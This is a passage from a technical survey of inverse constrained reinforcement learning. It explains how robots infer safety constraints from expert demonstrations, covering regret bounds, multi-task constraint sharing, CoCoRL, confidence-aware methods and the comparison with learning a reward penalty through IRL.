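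To be useful, the class $\mathcal{C}$ has to be large enough to contain the true constraint but small enough to let the robot do something the expert didn't. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the game reduces to imitation, because only policies with the expert's occupancy measure are at least as safe as the expert under every function in the class. Any other policy spends more time than the expert in some state-action pair, so it is less safe under a function that penalises only that pair.

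### The algorithm for a single task

The algorithm starts with any cost function in the class and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the expert's average total cost under the current cost function $c_i$ from the demonstrations, and make it the budget.
2. Train a policy $\pi_i$ within this budget by a primal-dual method.
3. For each candidate cost function, add up how much more than the expert all the policies so far would cost.
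4. Choose the candidate with the largest sum, after subtracting a strongly convex regulariser $R(c)$:

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\le i}\big(J_c(\pi_j) - J_c(\pi^E)\big) - R(c).$$

After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever cost function does best on validation data. The budget changes with the cost function, unlike in Gaurav and colleagues' method for soft constraints, which keeps the budget fixed.

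An example shows why the third step includes old policies. Two forbidden shortcuts, A and B, each have a reward of 3, and the expert takes a detour with a reward of 2. Each cost function in the class assigns a cost to each shortcut, and the two costs can total at most 1. The true cost function assigns 1/2 to each. The detour always has zero cost, so the budget is zero and a shortcut with any positive cost violates the constraint.

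Suppose the constraint player considers only the latest policy. When the policy takes shortcut A, the player puts the whole cost on A. The policy then switches to shortcut B, the player moves the whole cost to B, and the policy returns to A. This cycle never ends, and every policy in it takes a forbidden shortcut. A player that considers all past policies has seen each shortcut once after two rounds. All ways of splitting the cost then score equally, and a regulariser such as the sum of squares selects the even split. This split rules out both shortcuts, so the policy takes the detour from the third round on.

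The constraint player's regret is the total score of the best single cost function, chosen with hindsight, minus the total score of the cost functions the player used. In the endless cycle, the even split would have scored 1/2 in each round while the player scored zero, so the average regret stays at 1/2. With the longer memory, total regret stops growing at 1, and the average over $N$ rounds is $1/N$. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret tends to zero whatever its opponent does. The rule in the fourth step, follow the regularised leader, has this property when scores are linear in the cost function, as they are here.

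### What the theorem guarantees

Let $c^*$ be the true cost function and $\bar\epsilon$ the constraint player's average regret, with scores divided by the episode length as in the formula above. Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J_r(\pi_i) \ge J_r(\pi^E) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{c^*}(\pi_i) \le J_{c^*}(\pi^E) + \bar\epsilon\, T.$$

The proof is short, and each step depends on an identifiable premise:

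1. The budget is the expert's own cost, so the expert is always within budget, however wrong the current cost function is. If the inner problem is solved exactly, the policy therefore earns at least as much as the expert in every round.
2. An exact solution also costs no more than the expert under $c_i$, so the constraint player's score in each round is zero or less.
3. By the definition of regret, the best cost function in hindsight then has an average score of at most $\bar\epsilon$.
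4. If the true cost function is in the class, it can't score higher than the best one in hindsight. Averaged over the rounds, the policies therefore exceed the expert's true cost by at most $\bar\epsilon\,T$.
5. At least one policy does no worse than the average.

One line of the published proof swaps the policy's and expert's costs, but the theorem is correct. In the shortcut example, the bound is exact for the short-memory player, because its average regret and each policy's true cost are both 1/2.

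For standard no-regret algorithms, $\bar\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, limiting the extra cost to 10 takes 10,000 rounds. Kim and colleagues used 10 or 20 rounds in their experiments, and the bound after 20 would be about 224. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, but the bound is too loose to certify a robot after so few rounds.

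No step assumes that the expert is optimal, an observation Kim and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer. The demonstrator can be clumsy as long as it is careful, and the robot may earn more reward than the demonstrator did. However, the guarantee is relative to the expert's safety, so if the expert breaks a plate in one episode out of fifty, the policy may do the same. The guarantee also covers only expected total cost, so, like any soft constraint, it allows violations to be spread unevenly.

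### Which policy to keep

The theorem doesn't identify which policy meets the bound, and that can depend on the unknown constraint. Take the three paths from the previous section, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and suppose a clumsy expert always takes the one with reward 1. Each path may have any cost between 0 and 1. The first policy takes the path with reward 3, so the constraint player forbids it. The second policy takes the path with reward 2, which the player also forbids, and the third policy takes the expert's path.

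If only the best path is truly forbidden, the second policy is the best choice, because it is safe and earns twice as much as the expert. If the middle path is also forbidden, only the third policy is safe. The demonstrations are identical in both cases. Held-out demonstrations don't help either, because all three learned constraints permit the worst path, which the expert takes. They can show that a constraint forbids safe behaviour, but not that it permits unsafe behaviour.

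One way to avoid choosing a single policy is to draw one at random before each episode. The proof bounds the policies' average cost, so this mixture meets the bound whichever constraint in the class is the true one. But the mixture includes the early policies. If training starts with no constraint and runs for ten rounds, one episode in ten, on average, would use a policy trained without any constraint.

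### The premises in practice

The inner problem is never solved exactly, and the proof drops the resulting error terms. If we keep them and the policies exceed their budgets by $\kappa$ on average, the bound on extra cost becomes $\bar\epsilon\,T + \kappa$. Any shortfall in reward carries over in the same way. These errors add rather than multiply, but the oscillation of primal-dual methods can make them large. Kim and colleagues use PID multipliers to damp the oscillation.

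Setting the budget to the expert's own cost may leave no slack, because that cost may be the lowest any policy can achieve under the learned constraint. Slater's condition then fails. Kim and colleagues found that a poor early constraint could stop the policy from learning at all, so they add an allowance to the budget and reduce it to zero during training. They also start each round's policy by copying the expert's actions, and give the policy the current constraint value as an extra input, which they found crucial.

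The convexity premise fails when a neural network represents the constraint, because the constraint player must then solve a non-convex optimisation problem, and gradient descent may not find the best solution. Kim and colleagues replace this step with a regression that labels the policy's data 1 and the expert's data $-1$, and they limit the network's output to between 0 and 1. In a state that the policy visits three times as often as the expert, the best-fitting output is $(3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$. Without a regulariser, the game's objective would assign the maximum cost of 1 to any state that the policy visits even slightly more often than the expert. The regression gives a state visited only slightly more often a cost near 0, but the theorem doesn't cover this method. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same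 game and describes the learned constraint as a classifier between the policy's states and the expert's.

Theory for neural networks is more developed for learning rewards than for learning constraints, but it has a similar limit. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out that earlier convergence proofs for generative adversarial imitation learning show only that the learned policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert in expectation, not that the method recovers the expert's reward.

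The algorithm nests three loops, over constraints, multipliers and policy updates. Kim and colleagues' published settings imply 4 million simulated steps for one of their tasks and 10 million for the other, compared with 1 million and 2 million for training a policy with the true constraint. Learning the constraint therefore took four to five times as much simulation, even with the head start from copying the expert. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes sub-optimal performance on several benchmark tasks to this three-level structure.

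### Tests on a simulated four-legged robot

Kim and colleagues tested the single-task algorithm on Ant, the simulated four-legged robot from the previous section, which earned reward for moving in the positive $x$ direction. The hidden constraint in the first task limited its speed to 0.75. In the second task, the constraint was $0.5x - y \le 0$, which kept the robot on one side of a diagonal line. The experts were policies trained with the true constraint, and each task had 20 demonstrations. The learned constraint was a linear function of velocity in the first task and of position in the second, so the researchers had already told the algorithm which quantity mattered.

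They compared the results with their own version of the method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, which fits the constraint only once. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Task and method | Error in the constraint | Reward relative to expert | True cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, after round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position, after round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
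| Position, Chou and colleagues | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Velocity, after round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Velocity, after round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Velocity, Chou and colleagues | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

After ten rounds, the algorithm had recovered both constraints almost exactly. Its policy earned more reward than the expert on both tasks, with a lower cost on the position task and a slightly higher cost on the velocity task. On both tasks, fitting the constraint once was much less accurate than fitting it over repeated rounds. However, this comparison used a substitute for Chou and colleagues' original sampling method, which was impractical for episodes of this length.

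The first row also shows that the inner solver was far from exact. According to the proof, every round's policy should earn at least as much reward as the expert, but this one earned 569 less. It also had the lowest value under the true constraint function, so choosing the safest policy would have meant keeping one that performed poorly.

To test imperfect experts, Kim and colleagues added random noise to every action in the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for the velocity task and 0.5 for the position task. The algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraints, but its policies got higher reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees a policy but not recovery of the true constraint. However, the evidence comes from only three seeds.

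### Convergence with an unfinished inner loop

Other researchers have proved convergence without an exact inner solution, but only for simpler constraints or with a weaker conclusion. *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) studies several learners that each see only some of the demonstrations and infer both the reward and the constraint. The outer loop adjusts the constraint to make the demonstrations more likely, and the inner loop fits the reward and the policy. As in Kim and colleagues' game, the policy has to match the expert's estimated cost rather than the true budget, so that the inner problem always has a solution.

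After $K$ inner steps, the error is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. Halving this bound requires raising $K$ to the fourth power, for example from 100 steps to 100 million. The outer loop approaches a stationary point to within an error of the same order. Small changes to the constraint no longer improve the fit there, but the constraint need not be the best one. The theory also assumes hard constraints and costs that are linear in features chosen by the designer.

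The algorithm did better in simulation than this bound suggests. In a grid with three experts, where a fifth of all moves failed, the learners found 82% of the true constraints and no false ones. Their policies earned about 94% of the experts' reward, with violation rates of 1–2%.

*Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) avoids the inner loop by updating the reward and the constraint once each time new demonstrations arrive. The sum of squared violations over $N$ rounds grows no faster than $N^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a setting between 1/2 and 1. Even with $\eta$ close to 1/2, halving the bound on the typical violation takes about 16 times as many rounds. The reward may now be non-linear, but the cost must still be linear in its features, because Liu and Zhu found that non-linear costs can make the problem ill-defined.

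They compared this single-loop method with a double-loop version on a grid and in a simulator with two drones. The double loop took 7.5 times as long per round on the grid and 9.7 times as long with the drones, but it was somewhat safer. Its violation rate was 1.5% on the grid, compared with 4–4.5% for the single loop, and 2% with the drones, compared with 2.5–3%. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove convergence for a related method that first learns from similar tasks, so that a new task needs only a few demonstrations.

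Faster rates are possible in related problems. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, also solve the inner problem only partly and prove a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ outer rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Their method learns another agent's reward while interacting with that agent, and doesn't infer constraints.

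### How much exploration the learner needs

All these methods require knowing or simulating how the world responds to actions. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much experience a learner needs when it starts without this knowledge. They estimate the whole set of cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour while forbidding as few actions as possible, rather than a single constraint. As in earlier methods, an action counts as forbidden if it would have earned more reward than the expert's choice.

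The first algorithm, BEAR, explores wherever its estimate of the cost is most uncertain. The second, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still be optimal. Of six exploration strategies compared on four simulated grids, PCSE needed the fewest samples. On two of the grids it did not recover the full constraint, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the best route.

BEAR's sample bound is proportional to the number of state-action pairs and to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. It also grows as the smallest reward advantage that the expert gives up shrinks, so constraints that reduce the expert's reward only slightly are the hardest to learn. The bound scales with the discount factor $\gamma$ as $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is a trillion when $\gamma = 0.99$. The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the bound is far too large to guide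 the training of a physical robot.

Two of its assumptions are also demanding. The learner must observe an expert action in every state it visits, including states the expert would never enter. If the constraint is soft, the expert must be deterministic, although the best policy under a soft constraint is often random, as in the arm example.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this bound with one for a simpler method that learns the whole penalty $\lambda c$ as a correction to the reward. The bound for learning a separate constraint is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. They attribute the difference to the extra work of estimating which actions would earn more than the expert's. Both are upper bounds, so the true requirements may not differ by this much.

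## Why one task gives constraints that are too strict

A robot that learns from a single task can learn to treat every place the expert had no reason to visit as dangerous. Kim and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Training usually includes an entropy bonus, so the policy eventually enters every state it can reach, while the expert visits only the states its task requires. The constraint player's score is the policy's cost minus the expert's, so the player can raise its score by assigning a cost to any state the expert skipped, whether or not that state is dangerous.

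Suppose an expert makes toast and never enters the pantry, while the exploring policy spends 1% of its time there. Forbidding the pantry adds 0.01 to the constraint player's score and leaves the expert's cost at zero. The ban does no harm while the robot makes toast, but if the next task is baking and the flour is in the pantry, a budget of zero rules out every policy that fetches the flour.

Liu and colleagues call it a trivial solution to forbid everything outside the demonstrations. A penalty on the size of the constraint discourages this solution but contains no information about which unvisited states are safe. That information has to come from the designer or from more demonstrations.

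### Sharing one constraint between tasks

Kim and colleagues use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. Each task $k$ has its own known reward $r_k$ and its own expert $\pi^E_k$, but the transition probabilities and the constraint are the same throughout. One constraint player faces $K$ policies, each with its own multiplier:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi^E_k)-J_{r_k-\lambda_k c}(\pi_k)\Big].$$

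The separate multipliers matter because a violation gains more reward in some tasks than in others. If crossing a forbidden area gains 1 unit of reward in one task and 10 in another, a penalty of 2 deters crossing in the first task but not in the second.

Each round trains one policy per task with a primal-dual method. For each candidate cost function, the constraint player then adds up how much higher the policies' cost is than the experts' over all tasks and all past rounds. It picks the candidate with the largest sum among those that give every expert a total cost of at most zero. The budget is also zero in every task. The single-task algorithm used the expert's own cost as the budget, but a new task has no expert.

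If costs are never negative, the constraint cannot forbid the pantry once one expert has walked into it. The regression that Kim and colleagues use in practice has nearly the same effect. With only the toast task, where the policy spends 1% of its time in the pantry and the expert spends none, the best-fitting output for the pantry is $(0.01-0)/(0.01+0) = 1$, the maximum cost. Adding a baking task in which both spend 30% of their time there lowers the output to $(0.31-0.30)/(0.31+0.30)$, or about 0.02. A room that no expert enters in any task stays forbidden, so adding tasks helps only to the extent that they are varied.

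Kim and colleagues tested this on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The robot could pass through walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column and two starting positions on the left. The learner received demonstrations of all ten tasks but never observed the true costs.

After one round, the multi-task method's policies matched the experts in both reward and violations, and over further rounds the learned constraint grew closer to the real maze. The map of the learned constraint shows a wall in each grid cell where the network's output, averaged over 100,000 points, exceeded 0.5. A network trained on a single task had learned walls that were not in the real maze and would have blocked more than half of the tasks.

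Training ten separate networks and then averaging their outputs or taking the highest also failed, probably because both methods can forbid a cell that one expert crossed. If the other nine networks all forbid that cell, the average is about 0.9 and the maximum is 1. The demonstrations have to be pooled before training so that a single expert's visit can count as evidence that a cell is safe.

The test was easier because the learner didn't have to discover how to walk. A planner chose waypoints on a ten-by-ten grid, and controllers trained beforehand moved the robot in one compass direction at a time. It also helped that all ten goals were in the training data. The recovered map suggests that the constraint would transfer to a new goal, but the experiment didn't test this.

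### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which a constraint learned from several tasks will hold for new ones. One is geometric and would recover the true cost function $c^*$ itself. With a budget of zero, an expert who spends the whole budget satisfies

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu^E(s,a)\,c^*(s,a) = 0,$$

which is one linear equation in the unknown costs. Every further expert with a different occupancy measure adds another equation. Their lemma asks for as many independent experts as there are state-action pairs, all optimal for their rewards and all held back by the constraint. A floor of 100 cells with four possible moves has 400 pairs, so it would take 400 suitable tasks.

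No set of experts can reach that count. Occupancy measures obey one flow constraint per state, so at most 300 experts on the limit can be independent. 300 would be enough, because they would determine the costs up to their scale and a shaping term. The shaping term doesn't change any policy's total cost as long as the transition probabilities stay the same.

The motor-cooled arm from earlier sections shows this in miniature. It has one state and two actions, so the lemma asks for two experts, but only one policy uses the whole budget: working 75% of the time. With the budget subtracted from the costs, this policy gives

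$$0.75\,c_{\text{work}} + 0.25\,c_{\text{rest}} = 0,$$

so $c_{\text{rest}} = -3\,c_{\text{work}}$. Each step of rest pays for three steps of work, which is the true limit.

A more serious restriction is that every expert must sometimes take every available action in every state. An expert who never breaks a plate avoids the actions that would break one, so the condition can't hold for a hard constraint with non-negative costs, such as the walls in AntMaze. Kim and colleagues consider full recovery too strong a goal because it requires knowing the cost even in places where no reward would lead the robot.

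Their statistical condition asks for less. It assumes that tasks are random draws from some distribution, and that the constraint only has to work well on average over that distribution. For costs between 0 and 1 and a finite class $\mathcal{C}$ of candidate cost functions, the proof implies that

$$K \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{C}|}{\delta}$$

tasks are enough to estimate how much more every candidate charges the policies than the experts. The estimates are within $\varepsilon$ per step, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

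| Candidate cost functions | Error per step | Tasks needed ($\delta = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | about 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | about 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 212,000 |

A much richer class of constraints therefore needs only a little more data, but reducing the error $\varepsilon$ takes a lot more. The guarantee allows the policy's true cost to exceed the expert's by up to $3\varepsilon$ per step, plus the constraint player's regret. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and episodes of 100 steps, the $3\varepsilon$ term alone allows up to 30 extra units of cost. The guarantee also applies only to the average over tasks, so a rare task could be far more dangerous than the typical one.

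The AntMaze experiment had ten tasks, far fewer than either condition requires. The method probably succeeded there because the maze has large connected corridors and a network tends to treat neighbouring points alike. Neither of these helps when two states look similar but only one is safe.

### Mixing safe demonstrations

The multi-task game requires the reward behind every demonstration, but CoCoRL, the algorithm in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), does not. CoCoRL assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of features the designer has chosen, and it describes every demonstrator by the averages of those features. The cost of a mixture of two policies is a weighted average of their costs, so if both policies are within a budget, the mixture is too. All mixtures of safe demonstrations are therefore safe, regardless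 of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve or how well they achieved it.

Take two features of a car's driving: the share of steps spent speeding, $x$, and the share spent off the road, $y$. The true limits, unknown to the learner, are 20% and 10%. Driver A speeds in 20% of steps and never leaves the road, which gives the vector $(0.20,\ 0)$. Driver B never speeds but is off the road in 10% of steps, which gives $(0,\ 0.10)$. An even mixture has the vector $(0.10,\ 0.05)$ and respects both limits. Add driver C, who does neither, and the mixtures of all three fill a triangle:

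$$x \ge 0, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad x + 2y \le 0.20.$$

CoCoRL turns each side of this triangle into a cost function with a budget. Any constrained reinforcement learning method can then search for the best policy inside the triangle under a new reward.

The triangle covers only half of what the true limits allow. A driver with $(0.15,\ 0.08)$ obeys both limits, but CoCoRL rejects this driver because $x + 2y = 0.31$, which is above the triangle's limit of $0.20$. Lindner and colleagues prove that the safe set can't be any larger without further assumptions. The demonstrations would be equally possible if $x + 2y \le 0.20$ were the actual rule. Without driver C, the safe set would shrink to the line between A and B. It would then exclude a driver who never speeds or leaves the road, because the algorithm starts with no information that speeding is bad.

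Demonstrations from more drivers can reveal the missing corner of the safe set. If every demonstrator is optimal for a reward drawn from the same distribution as future tasks, the chance of missing the best safe policy tends to zero as demonstrations are added. For a safe set with four corners, the bound guarantees that this chance is below 5% after 349 demonstrations. But the number of corners can grow very fast. Ten features and ten constraints can give on the order of 100,000 corners, which raises the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee to about 29 million.

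In simulated ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and 10 restricted cells, CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. It stayed safe when the goals moved and when the share of random moves dropped from a fifth to zero. Three baselines that used IRL to learn rewards or penalties were unsafe. A simpler baseline picked whichever demonstrated policy earned the most under the new reward. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL until the randomness changed, when it became unsafe.

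The driving test used a simulated four-way intersection with limits on speeding, driving too close to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL earned high rewards and stayed within the limits. It also did so when the demonstrations came from traffic with cautious drivers and the test traffic had aggressive ones. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, and the car fell back on a controller that waits before the intersection and earns no reward. The limits allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps, so "safe" is a loose term here.

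Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only replay mixtures of old behaviour, so it may do very badly on a new task. The grid results partly support this. Every state-action pair in the grid was a feature, so mixing feature averages meant mixing behaviour, and choosing the best old policy worked as well as CoCoRL for new goals.

The driving experiments include a counterexample, in which CoCoRL learned to drive straight on from demonstrations of only left and right turns. It could do this because Lindner and colleagues built the safe set from just the four safety features, and a car going straight can have the same averages on those features as a car that turns. If the features had also included the share of trips that go straight, that share would have been zero in every mixture of the demonstrations, and the safe set would have excluded the new task.

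CoCoRL can therefore produce new behaviour if the designer knows in advance which features describe danger. Its guarantee doesn't cover dangers that those features leave out. Kim and colleagues' method needs a known reward for every task and a class of cost functions that contains the true one. In a kitchen, writing down the reward for making toast is probably easier than listing everything that could go wrong, so their multi-task game is the better fit. CoCoRL is the more natural choice for recordings of human drivers, because nobody knows the drivers' preferences but the main hazards are familiar.

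### When demonstrations are too few

None of these methods shows whether the demonstrations are sufficient. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and searches for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. Earlier Bayesian methods averaged over the constraints that fitted the data, which gives no such assurance.

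The algorithm uses a Beta distribution, a standard model for an unknown proportion, to represent its uncertainty about whether a trajectory is allowed. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and adds fractional counts for and against it. The algorithm uses a low quantile of the distribution, rather than the mean, as the permission. At 90% confidence and with no evidence against the trajectory, one matching demonstration gives a permission of 0.32, ten give 0.81 and a hundred give 0.98. At 50% confidence, one match gives 0.71.

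Having fewer demonstrations makes the constraint stricter, so the policy trained under it earns less reward. If that reward is lower than the designer needs, there are too few demonstrations for the chosen confidence level. The designer can then collect more demonstrations or accept lower confidence.

On a simulated walking robot with 80% confidence, reward rose as the number of demonstrations went from 100 to 200 to 300, and the share of trajectories with a violation fell below 20% in all three cases. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 70% confidence, violations fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method tested failed.

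These low violation rates show that the policies were fairly safe on these tasks. Subramanian and colleagues also take them as a sign that the confidence levels are accurate, but a violation rate doesn't measure how often the learned constraint is strict enough. A constraint that is 80% likely to be strict enough has a 20% chance of being too loose, and a policy trained on a loose constraint might violate the true one in every episode.

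### When demonstrations come from different experts

Pooling recordings from several people can make the learned constraint too strict or too loose. If everyone follows the same rule but has different aims, a method that assumes a single reward may forbid a route that one person merely disliked. If people follow different rules, a hard constraint has to allow everything that any of them did. For example, a constraint learned from a mixture of lorries limited to 80 km/h and cars limited to 120 km/h would allow a lorry to drive at 120 km/h.

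Experts who follow different rules need separate constraints. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a method by Qiao and colleagues (2023) that infers a constraint for each type of expert from a mixture of demonstrations. Each constraint is then inferred from fewer demonstrations, so the problem of unvisited states returns.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* covers experts who have different aims but follow the same rules. Its algorithm, MOCI, takes unlabelled demonstrations and alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each demonstration is to have come from each type of expert. It then updates each type's reward weights and adds forbidden states one at a time, as long as each addition makes the whole set of demonstrations sufficiently more likely. In one test, ten demonstrations came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from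 one who preferred rocks, and both had to avoid water. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden.

On a grid of 25 cells, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the maximum-likelihood method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network classifier of Malik, Anwar and colleagues in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Sorting the experts by type explains little of this gap. When the researchers restricted MOCI to a single type of expert, its error over 50 runs was 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two types, and this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. More of the advantage may come from learning the reward from the data, which the other two methods take as given.

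MOCI needs the number of expert types as an input, and it handles only hard constraints. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. Two experts with different preferences covered more of the grid than one would have, but both were heading for the same goal.

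## Whether a learned constraint differs from a learned penalty

ICRL algorithms use much of their computation on a primal-dual loop that finds the right Lagrange multiplier. Once training ends, the multiplier is a fixed number $\lambda^*$, and the policy maximises the ordinary reward $r - \lambda^* c$. Ordinary IRL could skip the loop and learn the product $\lambda^* c$ directly, as an unknown penalty on a known reward. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue for this shortcut in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their results support it for a robot that keeps doing the task it learned from, but the learned penalty can be wrong for a different task.

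### When the reduction is exact

In the single-task game of Kim and colleagues, the cost function $c$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the multiplier is redundant if the class of candidate cost functions is a convex cone, which is a convex class that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the multiplier and can't raise the game's value. It can't lower the value either, because every product $\lambda c$ in the original game is itself a member of the class. The budget doesn't affect this argument, because it is the expert's own cost and scales with $c$.

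Non-negative functions form a convex cone, but functions with values between 0 and 1 do not. Many ICRL algorithms use a classifier whose output lies in that range, so they need a multiplier to make the penalty large enough. The shortcut requires a network whose output has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues' regret bound then no longer applies, because it holds only for a bounded class. Hugessen and colleagues accept this because neural networks usually violate the bound's assumptions anyway.

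A second part of the theorem is that a standard IRL algorithm solves the ICRL problem if rewards and costs can be any weighted sums of the same features. In that case, $r - c$ can be any weighted sum of those features whatever the known reward is, so the policy has to match the expert's average on every feature and the known reward has no influence. Knowing the reward helps only if the class of costs is narrower, for example because costs can't be negative.

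### Results on simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues began with a plain version of maximum-entropy IRL that clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20. They then made three changes:

- They replaced the clipping with an output layer that shrinks negative values, and penalised the squared cost on the expert's own steps, where the cost should be zero. Elsewhere the cost can grow freely.
- They trained separate critics for reward and cost, because the reward stays the same during training while the learned cost keeps changing.
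- They periodically reset the last layer of the cost critic, because a network trained on early data can become slow to adapt.

They tested both versions on five simulated robots, with five random seeds each. Most of the robots had a limit on horizontal position. The main baseline was a benchmark implementation of Anwar and colleagues' ICRL algorithm. They measured the share of episodes with any violation and the reward earned before the first violation, and summarised each measure in four ways, such as the mean and the median.

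Plain IRL had a significantly lower violation rate than the ICRL baseline on three of the four summaries, and its reward was generally higher, but not always significantly. With all the changes, IRL earned significantly more reward on all four summaries and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. Most of the improvement over plain IRL came from the new treatment of the cost's range. Separate critics and resets helped slightly together, but neither helped alone. Results for individual robots were less clear. On three of the five, at least one version of IRL earned clearly more reward than the baseline with a similar violation rate, and on the other two the confidence intervals overlapped.

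Earlier work suggested that the primal-dual loop makes ICRL more robust to bad demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. Both ICRL and IRL kept violations near zero. IRL earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%. An older adversarial version of IRL earned no reward before its first violation.

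The comparison is confounded because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild the ICRL baseline on their own algorithm, but none of six settings worked consistently across the robots. They therefore don't claim that IRL is always better. Their experiments also used the same task for learning and testing. Anwar and colleagues' transfer test showed that success on the original task is weak evidence of success on new ones.

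### A new reward needs a new penalty

The motor-cooled arm shows what can go wrong. With a reward of 2 for working and an entropy weight of 1, a penalty of 0.90 keeps it exactly at its limit of 75% work. Suppose the factory changes the reward for working but keeps the old penalty:

| Reward for working | Share of time working with the old penalty | Multiplier the limit requires | Share of time working with that multiplier |
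|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.90 | 75% |
| 4 | 96% | 2.90 | 75% |

When the reward doubles and the penalty stays the same, the arm works 96% of the time and overheats its motor. Recomputing the multiplier brings its working time back to 75%. When the reward halves, the old penalty makes the arm work less than it safely could, since it would stay within the limit without any penalty.

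A penalty can explain the same demonstrations as a hard constraint but lead to different behaviour when route values change. Liu and colleagues describe an expert who always takes a route worth 9 because the alternative, worth 10, passes through a forbidden state. A penalty of 1.5 on that state would also explain the expert's choice, since it reduces the alternative's value to 8.5. If the safe route's value later falls to 8, a robot with the penalty takes the forbidden route, while a robot with the constraint still avoids it.

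The arm needs a different penalty for each reward, so no single penalty can work for all its tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every reward is known. Their example has one state and two actions, A and B. The robot may take neither action more than half the time, so the only permitted policy is an even split. Without an entropy bonus, an even split is optimal only if A and B have the same reward after the penalty. In one task both actions earn 1, so their penalties must be equal. In another task A earns 0 and B earns 1, so B's penalty must be 1 higher than A's, and no single penalty can meet both conditions.

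Kim and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to their multi-task method, because the method scales the shared cost function separately for each task. If the cost function assigns 0 to A and 1 to B, a multiplier of 0 works for the first task and a multiplier of 1 for the second. But when constraints are soft, separate scaling doesn't work for every set of tasks. In a third task where A earns 1 and B earns 0, the multiplier would have to be $-1$, which isn't allowed, so the robot would need a second cost function that penalises A. Hard constraints don't have this difficulty, because one cost function can mark every forbidden action.

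Lindner and colleagues' experiments agree with their proof. One baseline was given the reward of each demonstration and learned only a shared penalty, yet it broke the constraints in grid environments even when the tasks came from the same distribution as in training. In their driving simulator, crashes also lowered the reward, and IRL usually avoided them. It tended to violate speed limits and safe distances, which conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new reward. They suggest this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

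### Reward correction compared with constraint inference

Yue and colleagues formally compare ICRL with the shortcut, which they call inverse reward correction. The shortcut finds a term $\Delta r$ that makes the expert's policy optimal for $r + \Delta r$. This requires less of the learner than ICRL does, because a correction only has to make an action that the expert avoided no better than the expert's choice. If the avoided action would have earned more reward, a cost function has to give it a higher expected total cost than the expert's choice.

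This extra requirement makes their sample bound larger for cost functions, by the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ mentioned earlier. The factor is only about 11 at the discount factor of 0.7 they used on their grids. The two bounds aren't strictly comparable, though, because one limits the error in a reward and the other limits the error in a cost.

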